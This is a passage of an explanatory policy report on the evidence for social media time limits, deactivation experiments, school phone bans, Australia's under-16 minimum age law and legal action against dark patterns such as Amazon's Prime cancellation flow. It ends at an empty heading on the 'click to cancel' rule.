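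The dispute matters most for policy. SciTechDaily's *Ozempic Is Shrinking More Than Waistlines* raises the question of whether drugs can succeed where taxes and labels have struggled. They clearly can for an individual with obesity, since no sugar tax has come close to cutting anyone's weight by 15 per cent. But Britain's levy took sugar out of drinks for children and for people who never see a doctor, at almost no cost to them. The drugs protect only those who take them, and a company that loses those customers can still market the same snacks to everyone else.

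## Social media: time limits, blocking tools and abstinence experiments

People who want to use social media less have no equivalent of a GLP-1 drug, but they can change their phone's settings, install software that restricts access, or quit for a while. Researchers can assign these measures at random, which they could rarely do with taxes and bans. Trials show that people can cut their use considerably but on average feel only slightly better afterwards.

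### How the tools are meant to work

The mildest tool shows people how long they have spent on each app, which should help those who underestimate their use. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing both do this and also offer daily time limits. According to *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), most built-in tools let users override a limit immediately. These soft limits are only reminders, while a hard limit keeps the app closed and so acts as a commitment device.

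Apps such as One Sec, ScreenZen and Unpluq add a short delay before another app opens. The reasoning is the same as for the banks' 48-hour wait before a gambler can remove a payment block, but a two-minute wait is enough only if the temptation fades that quickly.

Switching the screen to greyscale makes the phone less appealing, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Blocking mobile phone internet for two weeks may boost mood*, but it leaves the posts and recommendations unchanged. Blocking apps such as Freedom go furthest, since they can cut off chosen sites or a phone's whole internet connection.

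Stricter blocking tools aren't always better, because people who can't lift a limit when they need an app may abandon the tool. But a limit that is too easy to lift does little.

### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the most informative test of time limits, a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants, recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

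A random 60 per cent of participants could set a daily limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day. When they reached a limit, some could extend it at once, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and the rest couldn't extend it at all. Limits were optional, but 89 per cent set one that was tight enough to matter, and 78 per cent still had one in the final three weeks.

Over 12 weeks, the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. This is a better result than that of prompting Finnish gamblers to set deposit limits, which did not reduce their losses. The limits would have saved 53 minutes a day across all apps if people had kept to them strictly, but many took extra time. About half the time saved on the six apps went to other apps on the phone.

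Separately, a random quarter of participants could earn $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That works out at $2.50 for each hour they stayed away. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments ended it was still 19 minutes lower than in the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes lower. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that using something now increases the desire for it later. (Habituation, despite its name, is nearly the opposite.)

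Participants predicted that the payment for using the apps less would have lasting effects, but they hardly cut down in the weeks before it began, when doing so would have made the money easier to earn. They also underestimated their future use by about 4 per cent, even though they had just seen their recent use in the survey. Showing people their past use therefore can't be relied on to correct their expectations.

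### How 22 minutes became 31 per cent

Allcott and colleagues concluded that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The limits reduced use by about half that much, and the rest of the estimate comes from a model.

The first step is to express the effect of temptation in dollars. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar per hour. The limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks. If the limits removed all temptation, then temptation raises use by as much as a subsidy of about $1.09 an hour would.

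The second step adds habit:

Next period's habit = ρ × (this period's habit + this period's use)

Each period lasts three weeks, and ρ is the share of habit and recent use that carries over from one period to the next. The speed at which the payment's effect faded implies a ρ of about 0.3. Combined with the model's other estimates, this means each minute of steady daily use creates a habit that adds about half a minute more. The 24 minutes due to temptation therefore add another 12, which add 6, and so on until the total approaches 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of the original 153.

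The 16 per cent was measured, whereas the 31 per cent assumes that habits keep compounding for longer than the experiment lasted. The model also predicts that limits will work better over time as the old habit weakens, but their effect had slipped to 19 minutes a day by the last week, perhaps because people lost motivation. However, most alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave a figure above 31 per cent, partly because real limits are unlikely to remove all temptation.

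Participants also differ widely from the average. In the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Users still get value from social media despite overuse. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

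### Quitting Facebook and Instagram

Using an app less does not necessarily make people feel better. In the payment group, an index of well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant.

A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. Men's heights, for example, have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would correspond to 7 millimetres and an effect of 0.05 to 3.5 millimetres. If well-being follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 moves someone from the middle of the population to above about 54 per cent of it, and an effect of 0.05 moves them above about 52 per cent.

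Two experiments in which researchers paid people to leave social media produced effects of about this size. In the first (Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The second, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), took place before the 2020 presidential election, was much larger and included Instagram. The researchers paid one group $150 to stay away for six weeks and a control group $25 to stay away for only the first week.

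| Platform and year | People analysed | Extra time away compared with control group | Improvement, in standard deviations | Middle person moves above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | 4 weeks | 0.09 | 53.6% |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | 5 weeks | 0.060 | 52.4% |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | 5 weeks | 0.041 | 51.6% |

The 2020 results are roughly equivalent to four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes", while everyone else's answers stayed the same. By comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. A small average effect could also mean that one person in ten benefits a lot and the rest not at all. The Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. After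 they corrected for having tested many outcomes, the overall Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers had app-use data for some participants. Among them, people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and moved nearly all of that time to other apps. So the experiment mostly measured the effect of replacing one app with others, and it provides little evidence about what would happen if people put their phones away.

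The participants were also unusual. Meta, which owns both platforms and helped run the study, invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 200 agreed to take part and completed the enrolment survey. They had to be willing to stay off the platform for $25 a week, which probably excluded many of the people most attached to it. Compliance was fairly good, though 15 to 20 per cent of those who were supposed to stay away still used the platform on a typical day. The estimates adjust for this.

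A person who quits alone also misses whatever their friends still share and arrange on the platform. If everyone left together, they would avoid some of that loss, so these trials can't show how people would feel in a country without Facebook. People who left Facebook in the same experiment also knew less about general news, though they may have believed less misinformation, according to *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024).

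### Blocking the internet on phones

Blocking all internet access on a phone leaves fewer apps to switch to. For *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues recruited 467 people who agreed to do this for two weeks using the app Freedom. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. Half started immediately, and the other half served as a control group for two weeks before starting.

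In the group that started first, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 once the block ended. Participants reported spending more time exercising, outdoors and with other people, and less time on news, television and videos. Well-being improved by 0.45 standard deviations, mental health by 0.56 and performance on an attention test by 0.23. The group still waiting did not improve.

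These effects look up to ten times as large as the effect of leaving Facebook, but the two studies calculated effect sizes differently. The election study divided the improvement by the standard deviation (the spread) of people's scores. Castelo's group divided it by the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores, which is usually smaller. If well-being scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the changes in them have one of 6, a 3-point improvement is an effect of 0.3 by the first method and 0.5 by the second.

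The paper also compares the effect on depression favourably with that of antidepressants. This comparison is weak because drug trials give the control group a placebo, so both groups expect to improve. There is no placebo for a break from the internet, and people who volunteer to block it may expect to feel better and answer the questions accordingly. The attention test is less prone to this problem because it doesn't rely on self-report, though people who expect to concentrate better may still try harder.

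Only 266 of the 467 participants set up the blocker, and only 119 kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The results come from the 313 people who completed every survey, and those who dropped out had started with worse mental health. Mental health improved by 0.68 standard deviations among people who kept the block on, not much more than the 0.56 in the whole group, most of whom hadn't kept it on. Either a partial break helps nearly as much as a full one, or expectations account for some of the improvement.

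A German trial supports the idea that a partial break is enough. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* compared people who gave up their smartphones for a week, used them for an hour less each day, or carried on as usual. Four months later, the benefits were larger and more stable among those who had only cut down. However, the trial relied on self-reported phone use.

### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

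Many smaller trials have tested breaks from social media, and researchers disagree about what they show collectively. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect on mental health that was not statistically different from zero. After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, part of a series introduced by Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt, attributes this result to mistakes in effect sizes, sample sizes and the choice of studies. *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response* argues that Rausch and Haidt's own analysis was also a flawed meta-analysis and could not support their claim that breaks of several weeks clearly help.

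The length of the break may explain part of the disagreement. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) removed seven of Ferguson's studies that hadn't tested a break and grouped the rest by length of break. Breaks shorter than a week made people feel worse by 0.175 standard deviations, while longer ones made them feel better by 0.156. An average of the two could easily be near zero. People may miss social media at first and then get used to being without it, which would explain the pattern. But only about 20 studies were left, and the researchers chose this comparison after seeing Ferguson's results.

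Newer reviews mostly find a small benefit:

- Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined 32 articles covering 5,544 people and found that well-being improved by 0.17 standard deviations. They called this "only weak support" for restricting social media.
- May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, found an improvement of 0.25 in depression across 10 trials, after adjusting for the tendency of journals to publish positive results.
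- *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 review of 35 studies, found improvements of 0.22 in depression and 0.36 in well-being. It estimates that a short worldwide reduction in use could relieve 17.5 per cent of cases of depressive symptoms, a big claim to base on trials that mostly lasted one to three weeks and involved students.

The 35 studies in the 2026 review had 7,160 participants in total, less than a quarter of the number analysed in the election experiment. Small trials produce more erratic results, and striking results are easier to publish. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being* rated 22 of 23 studies as low quality, largely because of how they selected participants and because people knew which treatment they were getting. Some trials found no effect. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*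 describes one in which keeping to 10 minutes a day for nine weeks did not affect people's well-being or academic results.

The election experiment is probably the best guide for an average adult who leaves one platform, and it suggests a benefit of around 0.05 standard deviations. A longer or more complete break might help more, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### Why few people use the tools, and why platforms offer them

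When the "Digital Addiction" experiment began, only 5 per cent of the people surveyed used an app to limit their phone use. Yet most participants used limits when the researchers offered them, and on average they valued three more weeks of access to the limits at $4.20.

Some people have no use for such tools. In the same experiment, 42 per cent said they used their phones the right amount. Others underestimate how much they will use their phones, so they see little need for help. Phone makers also hide limits in settings menus, whereas the researchers used a survey to ask people how much they wanted to use each app and then walk them through setting a limit. Fewer people would probably have used the limits without that guidance. In 2020, independent developers couldn't offer the same limits on an iPhone, so the experiment included only Android users.

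The low price, 20 cents a day, may also mean that even people who want help don't think it worth much trouble. Allcott and colleagues suggest requiring companies to prompt people to set limits, or to switch on a default limit that users can change. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed a default of 30 minutes a day for social media in a 2019 bill. A default would reach people who never open the settings menu, but it would do little for those who routinely dismiss it.

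Platforms have reasons to offer tools that people rarely use. A limit that users can dismiss with a tap costs little advertising revenue, and it lets the company tell parents and regulators that anyone who wants to cut down can do so. It may also keep someone who would otherwise delete the app. In 2024 the American broadcaster NPR reported on internal TikTok documents about a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for 60 minutes. In the company's tests, the prompt reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok measured the tool's success partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust in the platform.

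## Young people: school phone bans and minimum ages for social media

The trials in which adults gave up an app could not show what happens when a whole group of friends gives it up together. That question matters most for teenagers, who use social media largely because other teenagers do. Schools and governments can impose a break on everyone at once, and many have tried to, through school phone bans and minimum ages for social media accounts.

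### The collective trap

A person can use an app every day and still wish that nobody had it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) calls this a product market trap and reports a test for it among more than 1,000 American college students.

They asked the students to put a price on three situations, each lasting four weeks. Each student first said how much money she would need to deactivate her TikTok or Instagram account while everyone else kept using theirs. She then said how much she would need if the researchers were also asking the other participants at her university to deactivate. Finally, she said how much she would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants there, including her, to deactivate together.

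The students had a reason to answer honestly because real money was at stake. The researchers would later draw a sum at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. Suppose four weeks of TikTok is worth $40 to a student. If she asks for $60 and the draw is $50, she misses a payment she would gladly have taken. If she asks for $20 and the draw is $30, she gives up the app for less than it is worth to her.

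*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, gives the average answers of people who used each app:

| Value of four weeks' access to the average user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping her account while others keep theirs | $55 | $47 |
| Keeping her account while others are asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone keeping their accounts, compared with everyone leaving | −$24 | −$6 |

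The average user would therefore pay $24 to have TikTok off her campus for a month, but would want to be paid $55 to quit by herself. These answers are consistent. Suppose her well-being is zero when nobody at the university has TikTok. When everyone has it, including her, it is −$24. If she then quits by herself, she loses another $55, which brings it to −$79. She is better off staying on the app than quitting alone, although she would prefer that nobody had it. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$6 for staying and −$53 for quitting alone.

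Students who didn't use the apps were even keener to see them go, and 83 per cent of those without TikTok would have paid to get rid of it. Among users who wished the app didn't exist, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. A company can profit from this fear by making life worse for people who don't use its product. The brief's example is X, which hides full threads from anyone without an account.

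The size of the trap is uncertain. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would have paid for a month's collective break, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without the app. A month off with everyone else may have appealed partly as a novelty. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organizes collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. The participants were all adults. Bursztyn and colleagues think the same trap probably exists in other groups, which is plausible for 14-year-olds, but they did not test this.

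### Phone bans in schools

A school is the easiest place to take a whole peer group offline. According to the same brief, 34 American states and the District of Columbia prohibited or restricted phones in schools by early 2026. About 40 per cent of the world's education systems had bans by the end of 2024.

The best-known British study of school phone bans found no benefit to well-being. In 2025 Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools, 20 of which banned recreational phone use all day and 10 of which allowed it at some times or in some places. Pupils at the stricter schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school hours, and about half an hour less on social media. But the researchers found no difference in total phone use on weekdays or at weekends, or in well-being, sleep or classroom behaviour. At both kinds of school,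 pupils who spent more time on their phones had worse well-being.

This is weaker evidence against bans than headlines suggested. A school may have adopted a strict rule because its pupils were struggling, and Goodyear's group compared schools with strict rules to schools with milder ones, not to schools without rules. The comparison of 30 schools could also have missed a small effect. In the American election experiment, leaving Facebook altogether improved adults' well-being by only 0.06 standard deviations, a change too small for the school study to detect reliably.

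Also in 2025, David Figlio and Umut Özek studied a large Florida school district that banned phones for the whole school day. Because the ban covered every school, they compared schools where pupils had previously used their phones a lot with schools where they had used them less, expecting the ban to have a larger effect where use had been heavier. Suspensions rose in the first year, especially among Black pupils, and then began to fall. Test scores rose in the second year by roughly one percentile on average. Unexcused absences also fell, which may explain much of the improvement in scores.

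A national American study from 2026 is less encouraging about test scores. Hunt Allcott, Thomas Dee and colleagues followed schools that had started locking phones in pouches. Phone use dropped substantially, but average test scores hardly changed, with modest gains in high schools and small losses in middle schools. In the first year, disciplinary incidents rose and pupils' well-being fell. The disciplinary effect then faded, and the effect on well-being later became positive.

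In both the Florida and national results, the drawbacks of a ban appear before the benefits, because enforcing a new rule means confiscating phones and punishing pupils. An evaluation after six months will therefore record most of the drawbacks and few of the benefits. The results differ on attainment, perhaps because the Florida district is not representative of the country, or because pupils who lose their phones can still be distracted by laptops.

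Enforcement also affects the results. In a trial of nearly 17,000 students that Alp Sungu and colleagues reported in 2025, colleges in India collected phones at the start of class from randomly chosen classes. Grades in those classes rose by 0.086 standard deviations, enough to move a middling student above about 53 per cent of the others, and the weakest students gained most. A rule that phones must stay in bags could easily achieve less, because teachers have to police it while teaching.

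School phone bans don't cover the evening, when teenagers do much of their scrolling, so it is unsurprising that the bans have clearer effects on what happens in class than on mental health.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia's law, in force since 10 December 2025, applies at all hours and requires social media companies to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. Fraser and Griffiths explain in *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* that the bill left the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, to write guidelines on what those steps are. The regulator applied the law to ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty, and a child may still watch videos without logging in.

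eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports how this went in the first three months. It compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect with their answers in March and April 2026.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
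| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Said children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's use, among children who used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Fewer children had accounts, but children used social media about as often as before. eSafety estimates that around 61 per cent used it at least daily before the law and 58 per cent after, a difference that could be due to chance. Their sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and well-being did not change. Before the law, 44 per cent of the children expected it to affect them badly and 19 per cent expected it to help them. Three months later, 65 per cent said it had made no difference.

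Children who still had an account could give more than one reason. Half said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, 37 per cent said their account listed them as 16 or older, and 18 per cent said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7 per cent had used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and 11 per cent had help from a parent.

There are some signs that children moved to other services. The share using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent, and the share using Pinterest, which the restrictions don't cover, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent. But use of Reddit, which the restrictions do cover, rose too. The first survey took place near the end of the Australian school year and the second during term, so children's habits might have changed anyway. The study had no comparison group in a country without the law.

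The change in norms is the most interesting result, because a collective trap depends on what people believe others are doing. The share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed also fell, from 22.6 to 17.3 per cent. One teenager wrote that they felt less left out because more friends were now without social media. But the belief that everyone uses social media weakened much more than use did. Publicity about the law, and about lawsuits against the platforms, may have changed these beliefs more than the removal of accounts did. The beliefs could revert if children notice that their friends are still online.

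The law may have caused the decline in parents' awareness. Some children may be hiding their use, and some parents may assume that the law has ended it. But parents may also have been unusually attentive during the publicity just before the law began. Whatever the reason, a parent who doesn't know that a child is using an app is less able to help when something goes wrong there.

### Why the published figures disagree

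Australians have heard that the law removed millions of accounts, that it cut account-holding by 37 per cent, and that 85 per cent of young teenagers still use social media. These figures measure different things, so they can all be true.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 million accounts, later about 5 million | The platforms | Accounts closed or restricted |
| 49.7% to 31.3% | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, January to February 2026 | Children whose parents said they had an account |
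| 52.4% to 42.1% | 803 children aged 10 to 15, March to April 2026 | Children who said they had an account and had recently used the platform |
| 85% | Study in the *British Medical Journal*, June 2026 | Adolescents still using restricted platforms, with or without their own account |

The 4.7 million accounts far outnumber the roughly 2.5 million Australians aged 8 to 15. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) explains that one child may have several accounts, including unused ones. Companies had to remove the unused accounts too, because children could otherwise have switched to them.

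The 37 per cent in the headline of The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* is the relative fall in the parents' survey, from 49.7 to 31.3. In the children's survey, the relative fall was only 20 per cent. The parents' sample included 8- and 9-year-olds, and eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026) describes a five-minute survey that asked parents, a few weeks after the law began, about accounts their children had held before it. Some children may not yet have replaced a lost account by then. The children's figures deserve more weight because many parents were unaware that their child used social media at all.

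The two surveys found similar shares of children keeping their accounts. According to parents, about 69 per cent of children who had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still had an account there. In the children's survey, 71 per cent of those who had an account before also had one after, or 37 per cent of the whole sample.

The *British Medical Journal* study covered 408 adolescents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, says the 85 per cent figure is for ages 12 to 15, while ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) gives the ages as 12 to 17. The result is close to the regulator's 81.5 per cent for use of restricted platforms, and with so few participants, a gap of three or four points could be chance. Some of these teenagers were watching without an account, so the 85 per cent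 figure doesn't mean that the law failed to close any accounts.

### Platforms' compliance

At first, the platforms did only part of what the law required. In March 2026 the regulator reported that some had encouraged children who were openly under 16 to take an age check. Some let children repeat the check until they passed as 16, and parents often had no effective way to report an underage account. The regulator opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

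The government then proposed a bill to raise the maximum fine for systematic breaches from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and give the regulator stronger powers to demand information. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law* says the new maximum matches the penalties in competition and consumer law. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*), and a Senate committee backed it in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*).

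In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that the regulator was using new powers to prepare a Federal Court case against all five services. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that nobody had yet filed one. Meta had said in August that it was complying and had removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts. The company wants phone operating systems or app stores to check age once and pass the result to every app. That would be more consistent than ten separate checks and would also make Apple and Google responsible for much of the work.

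Critics disagree about whether tougher enforcement is wise. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the objection that the law has not had enough time to work, and the Institute of Public Affairs' *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) calls the new powers a licence for "regulatory fishing expeditions". But EconoTimes' *The government is 'doubling down' on its social media ban* (2026) argues that larger fines are not enough. A fine of A$99 million (about US$69 million) would be small for Meta, which took in that much roughly every three hours in 2025, when its revenue was about US$200 billion.

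A law that Parliament passed in November 2026 may worry companies more. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that companies could face fines of billions of dollars for failing to prevent foreseeable harm online.

### Countries that are following

Other governments acted before the Australian results were available. Malaysia chose the same minimum age of 16, and its officials have been exchanging experience with Australia's. In March 2026, Indonesia began restricting under-16s on platforms it considers high-risk. Brazil's child protection law, which also bans some loot boxes, requires under-16s to link their social media accounts to a parent's.

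In Europe, Denmark's government announced an agreement in November 2025 on a minimum age of 15, although parents could allow accounts from 13. The French National Assembly voted for a minimum of 15 in January 2026, and Spain's prime minister proposed 16 in February. These countries could provide the comparisons that Australia's evaluation lacks, because they are starting at different times and with different ages.

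### Privacy, speech and isolation

A platform can't find its child users without checking adults too, so a minimum age for children affects everyone's privacy. Australia responds that its law requires no particular technology and, as Newsday's *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026) reports, doesn't let platforms demand government identity documents. Companies can estimate age from a face or from behaviour instead. Meta's software scans posts and captions for clues such as birthday parties and school grades. People don't have to hand over a passport, but this relies on a kind of surveillance, and the estimates are often wrong. Stricter checks would catch more children but also collect more data about everyone.

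The objection about speech has reached Australia's High Court, which heard two challenges on 3 and 4 November 2026. Reddit and a campaign group, the Digital Freedom Project, argue that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. Reddit also says the law is too broad and should not cover a discussion forum like its own. The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026) reports that the government defended the law as a way to minimize harm. The government's lawyers said the burden on political speech was indirect and modest, and listed seven risks from the platforms' design, including addictive use, poor sleep and depression. The judges will probably take months to decide.

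The government has a stronger case that the minimum age places a limited burden on political communication than that it prevents harm. Under-16s can still read political material without an account and discuss it through messaging services, though they can't post on the platforms where much of the debate happens. The court must weigh that loss against the harm prevented, and the regulator's own survey has not yet found an improvement in well-being.

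The third objection is that the law isolates children who depend on social media for company. Before the law took effect, one child worried about losing touch with relatives overseas, and another used Snapchat to swap shifts at work. The regulator replies that it wants to stop social media from reaching children, not to cut children off from technology, and they can still use messaging services. After three months, 20 per cent of children reported a negative effect, and some found it harder to communicate or felt less connected. Fewer children reported a negative effect than had expected one, but most children had kept their accounts.

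Renee Jones, whose son was originally a plaintiff in one of the court cases, fears social media's effects on young people but thinks a ban leaves them ignorant of its dangers when they finally join. Supporters can answer that a 16-year-old is better able to learn than a 10-year-old. Neither side has evidence yet from children who grew up under the law.

Weak enforcement may make isolation worse. In the American students' valuations, the worst position is to be off an app while everyone else is on it, and a child who loses her accounts while her friends keep theirs is in that position. About 13 per cent of the Australian children had lost all their accounts after three months, and most of these children still viewed the platforms without one. Only 3 per cent of the sample had gone from having an account to not using the platforms at all. The early results therefore don't yet show what happens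 when a whole group of friends leaves together. The regulator plans larger surveys that will compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them.

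## Dark patterns: legal action against manipulative interfaces

Minimum-age laws restrict who may open an account, while other laws and lawsuits deal with how products are designed. Many of these target dark patterns, interfaces designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. In 2019 Arunesh Mathur and colleagues used software to check about 11,000 shopping websites and found dark patterns on 11 per cent of them. That is probably an undercount, because the software looked only at text.

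### Four common types

A subscription that is hard to cancel exploits present bias, because cancelling takes effort now but saves money only later. It also relies on people forgetting that they are paying. Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney studied what happens when a bank replaces a customer's card and the customer has to enter the new number to keep subscribing. Many people cancelled at that point. They estimated that inattention had raised the revenue of ten popular services by between 14 and more than 200 per cent.

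Some sellers hide costs until the customer is about to pay. StubHub, a ticket resale site, tested this on millions of visitors in 2015. Those who first saw the fees at the checkout spent about 21 per cent more than those who saw them from the start. Since May 2025, American sellers of event tickets and short-term accommodation have had to show the full price upfront.

Nagging means repeating a request until the user gives in, often with "not now" as the only way to refuse. Preselection makes the seller's preferred option the default, for example with a pre-ticked box. The European Union banned such boxes for extra charges in 2014.

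### How well dark patterns work

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz published the best-known experiment on dark patterns in 2021. The researchers told nearly 2,000 American adults that they were enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, which would be free at first and then charge a monthly fee, and that they could accept or decline it. Participants believed their own money was at stake, although nobody paid, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

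| Design | What people saw | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Accept" and "Decline" | 11.3% |
| Mild | "Accept" preselected and recommended; declining took extra screens with loaded wording | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | The same, plus compulsory waits on pages about identity theft and a confusingly worded final question | 41.9% |

The aggressive design made people angry, but the mild one didn't, even though it more than doubled acceptance. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has reason to choose the mild design. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild design. Raising the price hardly affected acceptance when the design used dark patterns. In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to declining increased acceptance the most, while messages urging people to act immediately had no effect.

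These were surveys about an unfamiliar product, and people may trust university researchers more than a shop. But being on guard may not help much, since someone who expects manipulation can still fail to find the right button. In a 2025 study by Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and colleagues, people tried to choose the most private settings on a mock video-streaming site, and dark patterns still led many of them to give away data.

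### The case against Amazon

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and video. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) put Prime's fees at $25 billion a year. It alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent and then obstructed their attempts to cancel.

Joining took one or two clicks. At checkout, a large button offered shoppers free two-day delivery, but clicking it also started a trial that would renew automatically at full price. The link for declining was much less conspicuous and read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". In one version of the mobile site, people who clicked the button became members even if they then abandoned their purchase.

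Cancelling took at least six clicks, through a process that Amazon named Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War:

| Page | What the member saw | How to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Account page | A menu with cancellation as the last of three options | Open the menu, then "End Membership" |
| First Iliad page | A summary of the benefits used, with links to deals and videos | "Continue to Cancel" |
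| Second | Cheaper plans and a warning about lost offers | "Continue to Cancel" |
| Third | Five options, including a pause | "End Now", at the bottom |

Members who clicked almost anything else left the process still subscribed. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites internal documents obtained by the news site Insider that show cancellations fell by 14 per cent after Amazon introduced Iliad.

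Much of the FTC's case came from Amazon's own records. Employees had reported for years that customers were joining Prime by accident. According to the complaint, an executive told staff in 2019 not to fix this unless they could keep subscriber numbers up, and one memo warned that a clearer sign-up process would cause a "shock" to business performance. Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by its number of subscribers, so unwilling members counted toward its target as much as willing ones.

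The FTC relied on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). This law covers "negative option" sales, in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges. The seller must disclose the terms before taking billing details, get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the first requirement, according to the FTC's *Stipulated Final Order*. A jury was to decide the rest, but the two sides settled on the fourth day of the trial, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

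Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. The FTC says Amazon must also provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the price and renewal terms during sign-up, and let people cancel easily by the same method they used to join. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing. Its spokesman said the company had "always followed the law", according to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*.

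The $2.5 billion Amazon paid equals about five weeks of fees from all Prime members, most of whom presumably wanted the service. Divided among the 35 million affected customers, it comes to about $71 each, or nearly five months of fees at $14.99 a month. If the average affected customer paid for longer than that without wanting to, Amazon collected more in unwanted fees than it paid. The true average isn't public, and the calculation leaves out the cost of serving these members and any extra shopping they did.

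### The "click to cancel" rule

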